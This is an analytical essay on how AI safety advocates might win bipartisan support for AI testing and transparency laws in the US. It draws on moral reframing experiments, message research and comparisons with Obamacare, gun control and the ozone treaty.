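*Moral reframing* means arguing for the same policy from values the audience already holds. It draws on moral foundations theory, according to which liberals care more than conservatives about fairness and preventing harm, while conservatives care more about loyalty, authority and purity.

Feinberg and Willer (2013), in *The moral roots of environmental attitudes*, found that environmental campaigners relied mostly on arguments about harm. They randomly assigned 308 people to read about the harm people do to nature, how contaminated nature has become, or the history of neckties. Conservatives who read about contamination scored 0.56 points higher on support for environmental laws than those who read about harm, and 0.29 points higher than those who read about neckties, although chance could explain the smaller difference. After reading about contamination, liberals and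 conservatives no longer differed clearly in their support for such laws.

The "conservatives" in this result were fairly moderate. The estimates describe someone one standard deviation to the right of the sample's average, and because the sample leaned liberal, that is only about 4.4 on a scale where 4 is the midpoint and 7 is extremely conservative. The result may therefore not apply to voters in a Republican primary.

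Feinberg and Willer's *From Gulf to Bridge* (2015) found that reframing also worked on other topics, and with liberals. The table shows how much more support the reframed argument produced than the usual one, on a five-point scale.

| Policy and audience | Usual argument | Reframed argument | Gain (95% range) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obamacare, conservatives | Health coverage is a right | Uninsured people mean more disease | 0.38 (0.03 to 0.72) |
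| Universal health care, conservatives | Same | Same | 0.26 (−0.02 to 0.54) |
| High military spending, liberals | The military unites the nation | The military helps poor people get ahead | 0.52 (0.18 to 0.86) |
| Same-sex marriage, conservatives | All citizens deserve equal treatment | Same-sex couples are patriotic Americans | 0.58 (0.18 to 0.98) |

People seldom appeal to their opponents' values without help. When Feinberg and Willer asked 93 liberals to persuade conservatives to support same-sex marriage, only 9% appealed to conservative values, while 34% contradicted them. Only 8% of conservatives appealed to liberal values when asked to persuade liberals to support making English the official language. Both groups knew that a persuasive argument could earn them a chance at $50. Advocates who live among people with similar politics probably make the same mistake when they argue about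 AI.

Later results are mixed. A study in Turkey reproduced the effect of the purity message, but in a preregistered experiment with 705 Americans, Kim and colleagues tested messages based on loyalty, authority and purity separately, and none reduced the gap between liberals and conservatives. Unlike the original study, theirs compared each message with a plain environmental appeal rather than one about harm, and asked about habits such as recycling rather than laws. But *Green and Good?*, an experiment with 715 Americans, did cover policy and also found no gain from matching a climate message to people's moral values.

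A message that conflicts with people's values does seem to put them off. In the same experiment, people judged mismatched messages to be less effective. Joyal-Desmarais and colleagues' meta-analysis of more than 700 studies found that messages matched to people's motives are more persuasive on average, though the results vary widely. The advantage was largest when the alternative was a message that conflicted with those motives. For AI, it is probably more important to avoid opening with an argument the audience dislikes than to find a perfect conservative argument.

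Reframing can also backfire. *Putting morality to work*, a University of Delaware dissertation, tried it on conservative Christians to build support for Covid boosters and sex education, and found that it can provoke more anger and counter-arguments. Advocates can also easily misjudge an audience, because many conservatives, like many liberals, value care and compassion above everything else.

### Good news about AI

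An experiment in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability* (Brodeur, Cook and Valenta, 2025) suggests that praising AI to reassure conservatives before arguing for AI rules could slightly reduce support for those rules.

Researchers randomly assigned 2,142 Americans to read that AI saves energy, to read that it uses a great deal of energy, or to read nothing. Participants then rated their support for stricter environmental regulation of AI companies on a scale from −100 to 100. The group that read nothing averaged 42. Reading that AI uses a great deal of energy raised support by 5.4 points. Reading that it saves energy lowered support by 4.2 points, but that result just misses the usual standard of statistical significance, even though the paper's abstract reports it as a finding.

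Both effects are small on a 200-point scale. The messages had much more influence on whether people thought AI was good for the environment, lowering that score by 29 points or raising it by 21. People can evidently change their minds about a technology without much change in their views on regulating it. Whether the message came from a scientist or a journalist also made little difference.

### Whether the effects survive a reply

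The reframing experiments described here mostly showed people one message and asked for their views straight afterwards. In a real campaign opponents would reply, so these experiments are better evidence of how people react to an argument than of what they would think after a month of adverts from both sides.

The experiment by Tappin, Berinsky and Rand is more encouraging, since it suggests that a good argument can partly offset a party leader's opposition. Timing also matters, because the latest of several competing messages tends to have the most influence, especially on people who know little about politics. An industry group that can afford adverts in the last week of a campaign would therefore have an advantage over a safety group that made its case in the summer.

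Feinberg and Willer cite an experiment by Kidwell, Farmer and Hardesty in which appeals to conservative values had a lasting effect, increasing recycling for 14 weeks. But no well-funded group was telling the participants to stop recycling.

The best experiment on reframing AI policy would show Republicans a national security argument for compulsory AI testing, then a reply that testing helps China, and ask for their views again a month later. Until someone runs it, it's reasonable to expect reframing to change support by a few points at most, and by less once the other side has replied.

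### Security, children and workers

Each of these arguments attracts different allies, who want different rules. The security argument works well with Republicans but does little to support rules against accidents. Protecting children is popular with both parties, but a bill that protects teenagers from chatbots may do nothing about a model that can attack a power grid.

Worries about jobs appeal to populists in both parties and may lead to limits on how companies use AI. Anton Leicht, who writes about AI politics, expects such limits to slow the adoption of useful AI and eventually hurt the workers they are meant to protect. If supporters of testing campaigned on jobs, many would be promoting slower adoption in offices and factories, which they don't want.

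A bill can gain votes by combining several subjects. For example, a testing requirement might pass alongside protections for children. But legislators might keep the more popular protections and drop the testing requirement during negotiations.

### Separating safety from bias and speech

Leaving disputes about discrimination and misinformation out of a safety bill removes the part Republicans most dislike. This approach worked for the sponsor of Idaho's 2019 law. The rest of the bill may also appeal to them more because, as Jungherr and Rauchfleisch point out, safety fits conservative ideas about security and protection.

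But the groups who campaign against biased systems have influence with Democrats. Suppose the Senate has 56 Democrats, and all of them and two Republicans support a bill with a section on bias, giving it 58 votes. Dropping the section would win over six more Republicans, for a total of 64. The bill would still have the 60 votes it needs if four Democrats then abandoned it, but it would fail if five did.

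Separate bills on AI safety and bias would keep most of the benefit, and safety advocates can still stay on good terms with people who work on bias. Attacking that work to impress Republicans would give Democrats a reason to distrust the safety bill and might not convince anyone on the right.

### Lighter tools

Disclosure rules require companies to publish safety plans or report incidents, but leave them free to release their models. They are cheaper than tests, need fewer officials and fit better with a deregulation agenda. They can also produce facts that both parties accept. Clear measurements of damage to the ozone layer helped to keep that issue fairly free of party conflict in the 1980s, and the Senate approved the treaty to protect it by 83 votes to 0. (Good evidence isn't always enough, as the fight over climate change shows.)

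Confidential reporting is an even lighter measure. American pilots and air traffic controllers can report mistakes to a system run by NASA, which removes their names before sharing the lessons. AI developers might be more candid under a similar system, but the public would learn less about which developers were careless.

Disclosure rules let a company report a serious danger and release the model anyway. The company still has some incentive to fix the problem first, because no company wants to publish an alarming report about its own product. The strength of that incentive depends on whether customers, courts or journalists react. Agreement on light rules can also hide real disagreement. In Illinois, many Republicans accepted compulsory audits, so supporters of safety rules who offer only disclosure may give up more than they need to.

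### Avoiding Congress

| Route | Why it may cost less | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| States | State Republicans are less tied to the president's successes and failures | Congress may preempt the law |
| Courts | Liability needs no new agency | Someone usually has to suffer harm first, and cases take years |
| Insurers | A private company sets the safety conditions, in return for a lower premium | Few developers will buy enough cover unless they face serious liability |
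| Government purchasing | It binds only companies that want to sell to the government | A new administration can change the conditions quickly |

Insurance may appeal to Republicans who would reject a regulator. If Campbell and Kay are right that people doubt a danger when they dislike the proposed remedy, insurance might also make some Republicans more willing to accept that AI is dangerous. But insurers set prices from past losses, and AI hasn't caused a catastrophe they could use to estimate future ones. Insurers also couldn't pay for the worst outcomes, so premiums wouldn't fully reflect them.

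Government purchasing has already become partisan. Trump has used it against "woke AI" and against Anthropic. A president who favoured safety testing could make it a condition of federal contracts, but the next one could use the same power to punish a company for being too cautious.

### The case for a committed party

Some AI safety advocates think their movement worries too much about party labels, and the Affordable Care Act, or Obamacare, gives them a strong argument. Democrats passed it in 2010 without a single Republican vote. In 2017 Republicans controlled both chambers of Congress and the White House but failed to repeal it, partly because millions of people had gained health insurance by then. If Democrats had waited for Republican support, the law would probably not have passed.

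Beyond votes on one bill, a committed party also offers committee staff who learn the subject, candidates who campaign on it, and officials who can make small changes inside agencies. When it loses power, it can still hold up bills, question officials and pass laws in the states it governs. An issue that both parties mildly support may get none of this, because neither gains much by spending time on it. AI testing, which is popular with both parties' voters but still not law, may be an example.

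Party conflict can also make larger changes possible. Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones, who study how policy changes, describe long periods when a small circle of officials and interest groups makes minor adjustments, interrupted by sudden public fights that produce major changes. If dangerous AI requires strict rules, quiet agreement among experts may never produce them.

Finally, much of the political cost may already be unavoidable. If many Republicans in Congress see AI regulation as a Democratic cause whatever its supporters do, weakening a bill to avoid that label gives up part of the policy without changing their view.

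Gun control shows the risk of this approach. American politicians treated it largely as a matter of crime and public safety until the National Rifle Association turned to defending gun rights in 1977. After the parties took opposite sides, some states adopted stricter background checks and others let people carry guns without a permit. A partisan issue can produce strong rules where the party that favors them governs, but existing rules may disappear elsewhere. That would be a serious problem for AI, because a developer in a permissive state can sell its models everywhere.

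The political scientists James Curry and Frances Lee have found that most federal laws, including most major ones, still pass with votes from both parties. Obamacare was also unusual in that Democrats briefly had 60 Senate seats. Hardly anyone would notice if an AI testing programme ended, whereas people notice when they lose their health insurance.

AI safety advocates argue most about Biden's executive order. Critics think it was careless to rely on an order that only one party supported, especially since a company could report alarming test results and still release the model. Defenders reply that Congress wasn't going to act, and that the order drew attention to testing and gave companies a reason to fix what they would have to report. The order lasted less than 15 months, so the critics were right that it was fragile. But the damage to relations with Republicans wasn't permanent, since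 one Republican later sponsored the FRONTIER Act with a Democrat.

### Allies on the right

Safety advocates who want Republican support have at least two groups to choose from. One is the "tech right", the investors and technologists around Trump, such as David Sacks. The other is the populist right, including Hawley, which is far more hostile to AI companies.

Before the 2026 election, Leicht urged safety advocates to make a deal with the tech right, building on a proposal by Dean Ball. The advocates would accept federal preemption in exchange for rules for frontier models. He thought the tech right was weaker than it looked, because it brings expertise and money to Trump's coalition but few voters, so it gets its way mainly on subjects that voters ignore. Populists could push the tech right aside as AI became more important to voters. Leicht thought populists would be worse partners, because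 they understand the technology less well and might not keep their promises. For example, a senator can propose a strict testing bill for publicity when it has no chance of passing, but may lose interest once in a position to govern.

Leicht also had a plausible explanation for why Sacks attacks safety advocates more than people who want to protect jobs. Powerful Republicans care about jobs and children, so dismissing those worries would start a fight inside the party. He saw no such defenders of AI safety among Republican senators, which made its advocates a safe target. If he is right, even a few committed Republican supporters of AI safety would make these attacks politically riskier.

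Some of his forecasts have held up well. He doubted that Leading the Future could repeat the cryptocurrency industry's success, because voters care more about AI, and the group did badly in close races. The FRONTIER Act was roughly the kind of bargain he wanted. But waiting until after the election improved the terms on offer to advocates, who now have a stricter draft from Lori Trahan. Waiting hasn't yet produced a law, and a Republican president still has to sign one.

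### A law now or a law that lasts

If one party passes a law alone, the other can undo it after taking power, but supporters who wait for both parties' backing may never get the law passed. An invented example shows how these risks compare over eight years.

Suppose one party can pass a testing law today and there is a 50% chance that the other party repeals it after four years. The law should be in force for an average of

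4 + 0.5 × 4 = 6 years.

Now suppose supporters wait for a law that both parties would keep, and that it has a 15% chance of passing at the start of each year. Waiting then gives an average of only about 3.9 years of protection. It is the better choice only if the yearly chance is above roughly 32%.

Urgency strengthens the case for one party acting alone. If nearly all the danger falls in the first four years, the one-party law covers all four, while waiting covers about 1.3 years on average. If the danger will last for decades, the law's durability matters much more.

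The example makes two assumptions that favor the one-party law. The first is that the law passes. A failed partisan attempt could leave supporters with no law and a worse chance of passing one with both parties. The second is that officials enforce the law for as long as it exists. Trump's treatment of the TikTok law shows that a president can ignore a law that is still in force. But the Senate's 60-vote threshold makes laws hard to repeal as well as to pass, so a testing law that did pass could well last longer than four years.

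### When to accept a party label

Supporters should accept a party label when that party can pass and enforce the rule without the other's help, and when the rule would do most of its good before the other party could undo it. They should try to avoid the label when they need the other party's votes, signature or officials. If the rule is urgent, they should accept a less durable law, but only if the party they are relying on can pass it. They shouldn't weaken a bill to win over the other party unless the concession is likely to bring enough votes to matter.

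Under this rule, a federal testing law should avoid a Democratic label for now. Democrats will need at least four Republican senators to pass it, and 11 to override a veto. The label would excite people who already support testing but put off people whose votes the bill needs. Trump's officials would also run the tests for the first two years, and they might barely carry out a law that embarrassed him.

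The most promising federal bill would probably justify testing on security grounds, leave bias to other laws, cover only the largest developers and have a Republican sponsor whom the party's leaders trust. Its supporters could accept preemption of state rules that the federal law matches or exceeds. They shouldn't give up compulsory testing, because Trump's order and the companies' accord already provide for voluntary measures. If Republicans insist on a voluntary approach, Democrats can use their control of committees to investigate incidents and prepare a stronger bill for the next president. That president would still face the 60-vote threshold in the Senate, so urgency alone wouldn't enable one party to pass a testing law.

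Democrats can pass a transparency law without Republican votes in a state they firmly control, their own officials will enforce it, and it can start producing information within a year or two. Being seen as a Democratic law does it little harm there, so weakening it to attract a few Republicans would usually be a mistake. Republican votes are still worth seeking if they require few concessions, as in Illinois, because Congress may find it harder to preempt a law that both parties supported.

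In a Republican state such as Utah, the same rule leads to the opposite approach. A bill there needs a Republican like Doug Fiefia to lead it, and arguments about children and the state's right to govern itself will probably help more than praise from national Democrats.
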